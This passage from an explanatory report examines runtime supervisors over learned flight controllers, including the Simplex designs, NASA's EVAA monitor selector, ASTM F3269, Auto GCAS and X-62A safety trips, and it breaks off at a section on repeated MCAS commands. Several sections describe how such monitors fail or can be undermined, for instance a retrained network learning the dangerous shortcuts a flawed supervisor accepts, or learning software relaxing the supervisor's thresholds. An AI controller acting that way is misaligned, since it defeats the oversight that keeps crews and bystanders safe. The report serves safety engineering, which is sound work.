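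Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, combined this design with a mathematical proof of safety. Their supervisor uses a function *h* that, like the safety margin in the descent example, is positive in states the backup controller can keep safe. It predicts *h* one step ahead and subtracts λ, the largest possible error in that prediction. The backup controller takes over if

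predicted *h* − λ ≤ 0

or if the system might leave the range of states for which λ is valid.

They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which the voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. A controller that steadily raised the voltage would have broken the limit after an average of 130.2 steps, and the supervisor switched after an average of 127.4. The switch therefore came about nine milliseconds early (each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds), with the voltage 0.46% below the limit. The proof depends on a model of the microgrid. In this set-up, the model's voltage differed from a more detailed simulator's by at most 0.08%, well inside the margin, but few models of a damaged aircraft would be as accurate.

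Damare and colleagues also found that retraining on the backup controller's actions worked about as well as simulating the neural controller's proposals. This is consistent with the pendulum result, because their software still stored each rejected action with its penalty.

### Does the supervisor make retraining safe?

In both studies, retraining the neural network cannot break the supervisor's guarantee, because the guarantee holds whatever the network proposes. This reasoning is sound, and the microgrid test illustrates it with a controller that was certain to break the limit without the supervisor.

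The argument fails if learning changes anything the supervisor uses. The Delft design, for example, updates a model of the aircraft's response during flight, and engineers might let the supervisor share such a model. In the descent example, the aircraft needs 125 metres to level off from a descent of 100 metres a second. If the updated model wrongly put the pull-up acceleration at 50 m/s² instead of 40, the supervisor would allow only 100 metres, and the error would use up 25 of the 30 metres of buffer. The same danger arises if the retrained network also estimates the aircraft's height, or if the software can relax the supervisor's thresholds to reduce interventions. Engineers therefore have to prevent the learning software from altering the supervisor's model, sensors or thresholds.

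Even when they do, retraining can make an accident more likely, because no real supervisor catches every mistake. With the failure rates used earlier, a supervised aircraft has one accident in 10 million hours. If retraining makes unsafe commands 50 times as common, the rate rises to one in 200,000 hours, even with the same supervisor.

Retraining could also teach the network the mistakes that the supervisor is worst at catching. In Neural Simplex, the network receives the penalty only for actions that the supervisor classifies as unrecoverable. If an error in the supervisor's model leads it to accept a dangerous short cut, the network can earn a good score for taking it. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

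The guarantee also does not ensure that the machine does its job, since a rover that never moves is safe. In the rover tests, unrecoverable actions fell by more than half after 50,000 updates and more runs reached the target, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 35 to 50. Similarly, a reconnaissance aircraft could need fewer interventions after retraining but become worse at finding vehicles, and engineers who looked only at the supervisor's records would see an improvement.

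### Retraining between missions

In August 2026, Schaefer set out Shield AI's position that models should not retrain during a mission. For each candidate model, engineers need a record of what changed, how they tested it and whether it meets defined performance standards. They also check for regressions, meaning tasks the new version does worse than the old one. That check could catch the loss of mission performance that a supervisor would miss. This is one company's policy rather than an official rule, and Schaefer does not specify the performance standards.

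Testing each release takes time, even with a supervisor. Twenty jets that each fly 300 hours a year would need six months to fly the 3,000 test hours that the learned component required in the earlier example. Monthly releases would therefore have to rely mainly on simulation, and a simulator may leave out the conditions that made retraining necessary.

Schaefer acknowledges that the usual cycle of changing, retesting and redeploying software is often too slow for the battlefield. Schaefer proposes moving the process closer to military units and automating more of the testing, but gives no figures for the time this would save. If an opponent started hiding vehicles under a new kind of netting, aircraft with a fixed model might keep missing them until the next release, and an error in that release could then reach the whole fleet.

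Retraining in flight might not solve this problem. The rover could learn from its mistakes because its supervisor detected them immediately. An aircraft that overlooks a vehicle usually gets no sign of its mistake, so a person would need to label the images. If the aircraft used its own guesses as labels, it could reinforce its errors, and an opponent could use decoys to make them worse.

Damage is a better reason to allow learning in flight, because a damaged aircraft cannot wait for a new release and can measure at once whether a correction is working. The F-15 system suits this case because it adjusts a small set of weights under strict limits and can return control to the conventional flight software. It may still be too slow. In one test with the jammed tail, the pilot noticed a clear improvement only after about 30 seconds of formation flying, which is longer than the X-15 lasted once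 its controls began to oscillate.

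## Which monitor prevails when several disagree?

Suppose a drone is flying towards a ridge that it cannot climb over in time. A light aircraft is approaching from the right, and a no-fly zone begins just to the left. The terrain monitor requests a right turn, towards lower ground. The traffic monitor requests a left turn, away from the other aircraft. The geofence monitor requests a right turn because the drone is drifting towards the boundary. All three monitors are working correctly, but the drone can't satisfy all of them.

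The drone could have been inside every monitor's safe set a moment earlier. Each safe set covers only one hazard, so a state can be in all three sets even if no single manoeuvre avoids all three hazards. A supervisor with several monitors therefore needs a rule for choosing between them.

### The parts of NASA's architecture

NASA designed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) around such a rule. Mark Skoog of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center led the project, which grew out of Auto GCAS. A mission program, which may contain learned components, normally guides the aircraft through a conventional autopilot. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe the parts that can override the mission program.

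Separate monitors cover terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and the distance to obstacles. When a monitor predicts that the aircraft is about to cross its safety boundary, it requests a manoeuvre and rates the consequences of not getting control. The weights for these ratings come from "rules of behavior", which a regulator or another authority can set and which may vary by place. *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), an Aviation Week interview with Skoog, gives the example of a drone that loads local rules on privacy and noise as it enters the airspace over Tulsa.

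The "moral compass" is much simpler than its name suggests. It compares the ratings and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.

That monitor requests a type of manoeuvre, and the command coupler translates the request into instructions for the autopilot. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), NASA's report on the project, the coupler keeps aircraft-specific details out of the monitors, so engineers can move them to another aircraft without rewriting them.

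The integrity manager checks the data and the health of the system, partly by comparing independent measurements using a model of how they should be related. If satellite navigation shows a sudden 100-metre drop while the barometer and accelerometers indicate level flight, at least one source is wrong. An earlier diagram of EVAA also lists checks on how long a monitor persists with a request and whether the mission is making progress. These could catch a monitor that keeps steering the aircraft away from something that isn't there.

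The second switch handles emergencies such as an engine failure, when the aircraft needs somewhere to land. It replaces the mission program with a forced-landing program, which the terrain and traffic monitors at the main switch can still override. If the forced-landing program were an option at the main switch, choosing it would shut out those monitors during the descent.

### Working through the conflict

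Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, ranks the main hazards for a small drone: a mid-air collision (loss of life), a crash into the ground (loss of property), and flying too close to other aircraft (a "behavioral" matter). The table applies this ranking to the drone near the ridge and treats the no-fly zone as behavioural too. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Monitor | Request | Consequence if refused | Rating |
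|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Left turn | Collision with a crewed aircraft | 100 |
| Terrain | Right turn | Loss of the drone | 50 |
| Geofence | Right turn | Entry into the no-fly zone | 10 |

The traffic monitor gets control, and the drone turns left into the no-fly zone. If this turn also clears the ridge, the only harm is the breach of the zone. Once the light aircraft has passed, the traffic monitor's rating falls to zero. The geofence monitor then has the highest rating and steers the drone back out of the zone.

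A majority vote would have sent the drone right, towards the light aircraft. Voting makes sense when several monitors check the same hazard, but here it would let two lesser harms outweigh a fatal one.

Which monitor prevails depends on the weights. A military operator might rate entering a neighbouring country's airspace as worse than losing a drone. If the aircraft carried passengers, a crash into the ridge would also kill people, and the designers would need a rule for ties. Skoog emphasises in the interview that the architecture does not set the weights.

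Even with sensible weights, the rule has a weakness, because it chooses one monitor and carries out whatever manoeuvre that monitor outputs. Suppose there is also a steep hillside on the left. The traffic monitor still has the highest rating, so the drone turns left and crashes. Crashing is the right result if the only alternative is to hit the light aircraft, but a sharper right turn, passing behind the aircraft, might have avoided every hazard.

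A better rule would compare manoeuvres. If *c*ⱼ(*m*) is the consequence that monitor *j* predicts for manoeuvre *m*, the supervisor would choose the *m* with the smallest value of

max *c*ⱼ(*m*)

where the maximum is over all the monitors. The left turn would score 50 because of the hillside and the sharp right turn would score zero. However, every monitor would have to assess every manoeuvre, so five monitors and eight manoeuvres would need 40 assessments. The earlier EVAA diagram includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that NASA had considered something similar.

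The ratings also have to account for uncertainty. Skoog describes them as ratings of consequences, while NASA describes the moral compass as "weighing the odds of safety". If a radar return has only a 5% chance of being a real aircraft, its expected consequence is 0.05 × 100 = 5, far below the 50 for a ridge that is certainly there. A supervisor that used severity alone would still give control to the traffic monitor.

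### Several simple monitors or one complex one?

A single monitor that considered every hazard together might have turned the drone back before it was trapped. Skoog objects that such a monitor would be as hard to certify as the AI it was meant to supervise. If each of three hazards has 100 situations worth testing, three separate monitors need 300 tests, but a single monitor that handles every combination could need a million.

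Hook and Skoog also expect several simple systems to be more robust than one complex system. Skoog compares the design to the way pilots check terrain and traffic in turn, and argues that it is easy to extend. He estimated that his team could add weather avoidance to the simulator in less than four weeks, because the latest version used the same collision-avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace. Sharing code leaves less to verify, but a bug in the shared code could affect all those monitors at once.

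Engineers still have to test separate monitors together. With five monitors, there are 26 ways for two or more to request control at the same time. The selector handles every combination the same way, so engineers can verify its code completely, but they also have to find out how the aircraft moves in each case. Control could also switch rapidly back and forth between monitors. In the ridge example, the geofence monitor might turn the drone back towards the light aircraft as soon as the traffic monitor released control.

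The selector is also a potential single point of failure, since, as Skoog puts it, "everything comes down to a switch". If it sticks, none of the monitors can act. The selector is simple, which makes such a fault less likely, but it cannot correct a bad rating. A false alarm usually causes an unnecessary manoeuvre in a system with one monitor, but when there are several it can block a real alarm. A traffic monitor that detected a non-existent aircraft and rated the threat at 100 could keep control while the drone flew into the ridge. The integrity manager is supposed to prevent this, so it has to be as trustworthy as the selector.

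### What NASA tested

NASA began flying the first version of EVAA on a small drone in May 2017 to see how monitors behaved together when engineers had not integrated them with one another. Skoog's slides show control passing between waypoint following, the geofence monitor and the ground-collision monitor near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. Skoog presents the conflicts as successfully resolved but does not report the number of attempts or failures. Both hazards were stationary, which makes them easier to predict than another aircraft.

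The second version was meant for the HQ-90, a drone with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet, with radar and other sensors for detecting traffic. Aviation Week reported in May 2021 that flights were expected later that year. The pandemic kept the team from completing them, according to NASA, and the engineers tested the software in simulators instead.

NASA reports that the simulated system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far better than the standards then being considered for small drones. The forced-landing program was at least as safe as a human pilot flying within sight of the aircraft, at least in rural and wilderness areas, and the team inspected many of its chosen landing sites in person. The 2021 report adds that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could exceed human capabilities in highly complex situations. These results are encouraging, but a simulator may leave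 out late or false detections of traffic, which could make the selector choose the wrong monitor.

### The ASTM standard

EVAA also shaped an industry standard, F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. Skoog had discussed the idea with the FAA in 2015, and the FAA approached ASTM that December, according to the timeline in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* (Skoog, 2017). A working group started in February 2016 and finished a draft in November, six months before EVAA first flew, so the standard began from the design and earlier research rather than from EVAA's flight results. ASTM approved the first edition in September 2017.

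ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the second edition, describes four kinds of component around an unverified "complex function", such as a neural network. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor checks for danger, one or more backup controllers provide a recovery, and a switch passes on a single output. These components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that this is the level the complex function would otherwise need. If a neural network does a job that calls for the highest level, the supervisor must meet that level even if the network does not.

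The standard also requires designers to work out the supervisor's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it can both detect a problem and recover from it. If the terrain monitor has no map of an area, or the pull-up works only above a certain speed, designers must extend the coverage or forbid the aircraft to operate outside it.

This test does not solve the ridge problem, because the drone can have a working monitor and a suitable recovery for each hazard and still have no manoeuvre that avoids them all. Designers would also need to check combinations of hazards, or make the monitors act early enough to leave room for another manoeuvre.

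#### What changed in 2021

The first edition already allowed several backup controllers and advised designers to set priorities according to the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and the time each recovery would take. The revision added a design with several monitors and drew on the EVAA research. The monitors can recommend different recoveries, but the switch must receive one unambiguous choice. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the revision, describe a draft that required a clear priority rule without prescribing one. They called for more research on how to choose between monitors.

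The 2021 edition covers multiple run-time assurance systems only if they do not compete to produce the same output. A designer could not meet this requirement by attaching two independent supervisors to the same autopilot. For example, a terrain supervisor from one company and a traffic supervisor from another would have to feed a common selector.

The revision broadened the standard in other ways. The safety monitor may now check the complex function directly, as well as the behaviour of the aircraft. A human may act as the complex function or as the backup. New examples include an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with both an automatic backup and a pilot who can take over. The revision also allows upgrades to the complex function after initial certification, with as little change to the approval as possible. Compliance does not amount to certification, though, because the standard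 leaves hardware and software integration to other procedures and a developer still has to convince the aviation authority.

### Shield AI's flight tests

Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which is working with Shield AI on a multi-monitor supervisor for Shield AI's Hivemind software. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three rounds of flights that year.

| Month | Aircraft | Scenario | Outcome |
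|---|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | Simulated terrain ahead | "Pull Up" alerts only |
| August | Believer, a remote-control aircraft | Hivemind steered towards simulated terrain | The monitor intervened and prevented a simulated impact |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | Traffic overtaking, head-on, crossing at a shallow angle and in the path of a climb | The separation monitor was in use, with no separate result for each case |
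| November | Bearhawk 5 | Traffic on the right and terrain nearby | The aircraft turned left and climbed to avoid a collision |

Of these tests, only the August flights clearly show a monitor overriding Hivemind. In June, the software warned of danger but did not take control. Logan's account of November does not make clear whether the software flew the manoeuvres or a pilot followed its advice.

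Only the last test combined terrain and traffic, and one manoeuvre avoided both. It was a useful check that the monitors could work together, but the supervisor did not have to accept one harm to avoid a worse one. To test that, the engineers would need a case like the ridge, where even the best available manoeuvre breaks a rule.

Logan wrote that Shield AI intended to include the multi-monitor supervisor in its software development kit by mid-2026. The company had announced no such release by early December. When it announced in July that Honeywell would build on the kit, it called certification the central challenge but did not mention the supervisor (Shield AI, 2026). In October, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Hivemind had helped Honeywell reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54. Customers may have received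 the supervisor without a public announcement, since Shield AI's product page, *Hivemind Solutions*, already advertised components based on the 2021 standard as part of the company's engineering service.

Shield AI won a production contract for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme in June 2026, and by November its Hivemind software had flown several of the jets in formation, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. Formation flying makes the choice of weights harder. A traffic monitor with ordinary civil separation distances would keep trying to break up the formation, but one that ignored nearby teammates could miss a real collision.

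## What have flight tests and service shown?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest service record of any automatic supervisor on a fighter. It entered service on U.S. Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It supervises a human pilot and takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground. Learned agents have a shorter record, which began in December 2022 and comes largely from test aircraft with a safety pilot on board.

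### Auto GCAS: a supervisor over a human pilot

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually after passing out, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The system uses the jet's position, a model of its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It is a switching supervisor that takes over only at almost the last moment.

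The system triggers late because fighter pilots dive at targets and cross ridges at low altitude on purpose, and generous margins would keep interrupting them. This leaves little room for error, so the map, the position and the performance model all have to be accurate. The pilot can also override the system. Engineers would probably leave this feature out of a supervisor over a learned agent, because the supervisor couldn't reliably constrain an agent that was able to override it.

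#### The rescue of May 2016

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude just above 11,000 feet and gave the command to pull up at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

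The voice warning and the radio calls both depended on a conscious pilot, so they were not independent safeguards. A second instructor or a louder alarm would have had the same weakness. Auto GCAS worked because it could move the controls without the pilot.

The jet had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, starting the recovery about three seconds later would have used up all the remaining height. The student also woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin, so the automatic pull-up does not account for all of that margin.

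#### How many crashes has it prevented?

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said automatic ground collision avoidance had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on December 2. The government's count, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is slightly lower at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but it may be older.

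The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but the rescues alone cannot establish that figure. Even if the system had worked in all 12 emergencies it faced, that would show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 78% of the time. Showing 98% with the same confidence would take 149 rescues without a failure. Calculating the actual success rate would also require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground, which neither organisation reports with its count of rescues.

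Auto GCAS cannot prevent some crashes because it needs working computers and an aircraft that can fly the recovery. An investigation found that a US F-16C crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Auto GCAS offers little protection against that kind of failure.

Other losses involved jets that did not have the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) describes several in Taiwan, where one F-16 flew into a mountain in 2018 and two more crashed between 2020 and 2022 after their pilots passed out. In December 2025, another Taiwanese pilot passed out and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before the pilot woke to a wingman's repeated calls and pulled up. The emergency resembled the one over Arizona, except that this pilot had to wake in time to survive.

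A month later, a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on data from the jet's mission computer. If that computer had failed, Auto GCAS would have failed too. A count of rescues would not reveal this possible common-cause failure.

Taiwan has waited years for Auto GCAS because its F-16s have analogue flight controls and the system needs digital ones. Its defence minister said in January that installation should begin by the end of 2026 and finish a year later. The U.S. Air Force says American engineers have a similar project to add digital cards to the analogue flight computers of older F-16s. It says the same team tests fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field, which shows that even a supervisor with a good record has needed corrections in service.

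Confidence in the system is nevertheless spreading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will fit it to two more types of jet, and Israel is buying it for its F-16s.

#### Does this record apply to AI?

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a supervisor can take control of a fighter from its primary controller and save the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about how safe a learned agent would be under the same supervisor, because the agent might need rescuing far more often. Known rescues average about one a year. If a fleet flown by learned agents had 1,000 emergencies a year, a supervisor that succeeded 98% of the time would still fail to save 20 aircraft.

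### How the X-62A takes control from an agent

The X-62A, a modified F-16, has a system that supervises learned agents. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to the trade publication The Air Current. The automatic recovery is a short manoeuvre, after which the pilot, as the backup controller, can fly the jet home.

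Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because the situation seems to keep getting worse before it slowly improves. As in the descent example, the limits must therefore leave room for what happens after the supervisor acts.

Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet for machine learning in 2022. This illustrates the Simplex principle that a supervisor need not change when the software beneath it does. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said the test team rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. There have been too few flights to confirm that judgement statistically.

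The trips also made testing faster. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could switch agents on the jet in minutes. They could also revise an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

### From simulated dogfights to live infrared data

The first agents to fly the X-62A came from two programmes, which shared 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flew dogfights, and agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the dogfights also used simulated opponents and weapons. The ACE programme manager reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, ACE put an agent in a dogfight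 against a real aircraft flown by a human.

Later tests gave agents new tasks and replaced more of the simulated elements with real ones.

#### Evading a missile

Late in 2025, the X-62A flew a series of missile-evasion tests called Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026. The crew received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The agent then chose a defensive manoeuvre and flew it without the pilot touching the controls.

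Before the flights, the developers trained the agent on billions of simulated missions and checked it in a detailed F-16 simulator. It then flew more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or condition, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026). Between flights, engineers replayed the data in simulation and sometimes returned a revised agent to the jet within hours.

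The tests are useful evidence that manoeuvres learned in simulation can carry over to a real fighter. They are much weaker evidence that the fighter would survive a real missile, which might not fly as it does in the simulation. If the flights used the same missile model as the training, neither would have revealed an error in it.

The 100 test points also give only a rough idea of reliability. If the same version of the agent had flown them all without a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such manoeuvres fail dangerously. Engineers revised the agent during testing, so the evidence for the final version is weaker.

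#### Intercepting a real aircraft

The 27 intercepts of April 2026, flown in a test called HAVE HEAT, used live target data. An infrared sensor pod tracked a T-38 jet by its heat, and the AI agent used the data to fly the X-62A into position for an attack. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Integration and ground testing took three months, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

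Live data made the test considerably harder because real sensor readings can be noisy, incomplete and ambiguous. An agent trained on clean simulated tracks might chase a false target or lose a real one. Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not give the number of attempts or say whether the T-38 tried to get away. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in ten.

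#### Enforcing the operator's limits

The other April trial, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to supervision. It included tests of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within operational limits set by the user (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The safety trips protect the aircraft itself, while an operator's limits can also serve the mission, for instance by keeping a jet out of another unit's airspace even when it could fly there safely.

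It is unclear how the engineers tested these rules. DefenseScoop reports that they installed another company's agent to evaluate the rules, whereas Kohler lists the agent and the rules as separate parts of the trial. The rules had to constrain unfamiliar software in the first account, but in the second they may have been tested only against scripted commands, which would be easier to predict.

Neither account lists the limits, the number of attempts to cross them or the results. The published accounts of HAVE HEAT also leave out how often the safety trips activated and how often the safety pilot took over.

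What the tests show depends on these intervention rates. An agent could complete eight flights safely without a single trip, or only because trips stopped it 40 times. The first result would be evidence for the agent but would barely test the supervisor, while the second would be evidence for the supervisor and against the agent. The published results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

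### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The jets in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme are uncrewed, so they have no safety pilot on board. Their mission autonomy, or "AI pilot", is separate from the flight autonomy and takes directions from a human operator. In one test of the YFQ-42A, an operator switched on Collins Aerospace mission software from a ground console, then sent the jet commands for more than four hours. The jet followed them accurately, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. The flight showed that software from two companies could work together through the standard interface. It probably did little to test whether the flight software could reject a dangerous command, since an operator in a normal test has no reason to send one.

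#### The crash of April 2026

The programme's publicly known crash began in the conventional layer. A YFQ-42A crashed on April 6 because its new autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The crash, shortly after take-off, destroyed the jet but injured nobody, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, technical authorities approved a software fix, and flights resumed after about six weeks.

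A supervisor might not have helped if it used the same weight estimate. Suppose an aircraft is 10% heavier than estimated. The lift that should produce a 5g pull-up then produces only about 4.5g. Because 1g of that only offsets gravity, the aircraft's upward acceleration is 11% lower than the supervisor calculates. At a descent speed of 200 metres a second, the 30-metre buffer in the earlier example covers a shortfall of less than 6%. An independent check on weight, perhaps by comparing the commanded and measured acceleration, could reveal such an error. Soon after take-off, though, the aircraft may be too low for the warning to help.

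General Atomics does not say whether any monitor detected the problem before impact. That information would help engineers on other programmes more than the general finding of a miscalculation, because it would show whether a safeguard was missing, failed to detect the error or acted too late.

#### Production and the first missile launches

The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for both jets in June (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). In July, the YFQ-44A made the programme's first missile launch, firing an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The software searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the software then released the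 missile (New Atlas, *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, 2026).

The YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target, according to a December 1 report (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). Both launches took place in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert.

A real launch, unlike a simulated one, tests whether the missile separates cleanly and how the aircraft responds to the sudden loss of weight, which may require it to adjust its balance. Because the target was digital, the test did not show whether the software could find and identify a real aircraft through its own sensors.

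### What do the test conditions leave open?

The table compares what was real in each test with what the engineers simulated or made harmless.

| Test | Real | Simulated or inert | Human safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A combat, December 2022 | A fighter flown by learned agents | Opponents and weapons | Safety pilot on board |
| X-62A missile evasion, late 2025 | Defensive manoeuvres | Missile and warning | Safety pilot on board |
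| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Target aircraft and infrared data | No weapon launch reported | Safety pilot on board |
| YFQ-44A launch, July 2026 | Uncrewed jet and missile release | Target simulated, missile inert | Operator gives the order to fire |

New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers test this way to isolate one problem at a time, so that a fault in one part does not distort the test of another. Real opponents, sensor data and missile launches have gradually replaced simulated ones, but in separate tests and on different aircraft. In none of the tests in the table did an uncrewed jet use its own sensors to find a real target and then fire at it.

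Because the X-62A carries a safety pilot, its flights don't show what would happen after the supervisor trips if nobody could take over. Its automatic system only has to stabilise the jet for long enough to hand it to a person. The backup controller on an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link might have to fly home and land.

Flight tests with a safety pilot also leave it unclear how many dangers the automatic limits would miss. A good safety pilot takes over as soon as something looks wrong, perhaps before any limit trips, so a programme's lack of accidents may be due more to its pilots than to its supervisor. If pilots take over five times during a test programme, the limits might have caught all five problems a second later, or none of them. Engineers could replay each case in simulation to find out, but outsiders cannot do this without the records.

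Tests in cleared airspace also don't show how a supervisor deals with aircraft that appear unexpectedly, or with conflicts like the one between terrain, traffic and a no-fly zone in the previous section. A supervisor that handled these conflicts badly could still have a clean record in an empty test range. In war, an opponent would also try to jam sensors and create false targets. DARPA's outgoing programme manager acknowledged in July that hard questions remain about whether combat AI can perform reliably and earn trust in such conditions. DARPA's next programme will use modified F-16s to fly several agents in more complex scenarios.

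Engineers can test a supervisor by programming the agent to head for a limit on purpose, rather than waiting for it to make a rare mistake. Shield AI did this when it steered a small aircraft towards simulated terrain. The X-62A is well suited to such tests because a pilot can step in if the supervisor fails. But at the April rate of 27 runs in eight flights, the 30,000 supervisor trials in the earlier example would take almost 9,000 flights, so most of the trials would have to run in simulation. Engineers would use the flights mainly to check that the simulator is accurate.

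## How can the supervisor itself cause the failure?

Steering an agent towards a limit tests whether the supervisor acts when it should, but not what happens when the supervisor has bad information or takes control for no reason. Because the supervisor has final authority over the aircraft's commands, its mistakes can go straight to the control surfaces. The table lists five kinds of mistake, using the earlier descent example.

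| Failure | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a danger | The aircraft flies into a radio mast | The mast is missing from the terrain map |
| Intervenes without cause | The aircraft climbs out of safe level flight | The altimeter reads too low |
| Intervenes too late | The pull-up starts with too little height left | The altimeter reads too high |
| Chooses a harmful remedy | The pull-up steepens the dive | The aircraft is upside down and the attitude sensor shows it upright |
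| Fails to return control | The aircraft keeps climbing until it loses too much speed | The altimeter sticks at a low reading, so the release condition is never met |

### A wrong height

In the example, an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second needs 175 metres to level off, and the supervisor takes over when the altimeter shows 215 metres. If the altimeter reads 50 metres too high, the aircraft is actually at 165 metres when the supervisor takes over. It loses 50 metres before the pull-up begins, which leaves 115 metres for a pull-up that needs 125. It hits the ground while still descending at 28 metres a second, or up to 40 if the takeover comes at the end of a checking interval.

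Only the altimeter has failed. The supervisor's log would record a recovery that started on time and a height of 50 metres above the ground at impact.

If the altimeter reads 50 metres too low, the supervisor takes over at 265 metres and the aircraft levels off at 90 metres, a safe but unnecessary intervention. In level flight, where only the 30-metre buffer applies, the supervisor would pull the aircraft up whenever it went below 80 metres.

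With a second altimeter, the supervisor could detect that the two readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. To avoid the ground, it can use the lower reading, which makes late recoveries rarer but needless ones more common. To enforce a maximum altitude, the cautious choice is the higher reading.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a false reading from one sensor on each plane caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

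Boeing had fitted larger engines and added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like older 737s. MCAS contained no AI and was not designed to keep the aircraft inside a safe set. But it could move a control surface against the pilots' wishes, so its failure closely resembles that of a faulty supervisor.

The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS responded to a high angle by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It acted only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. Its conditions did not include height above the ground, so it could push the nose down just after take-off.

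#### Repeated commands

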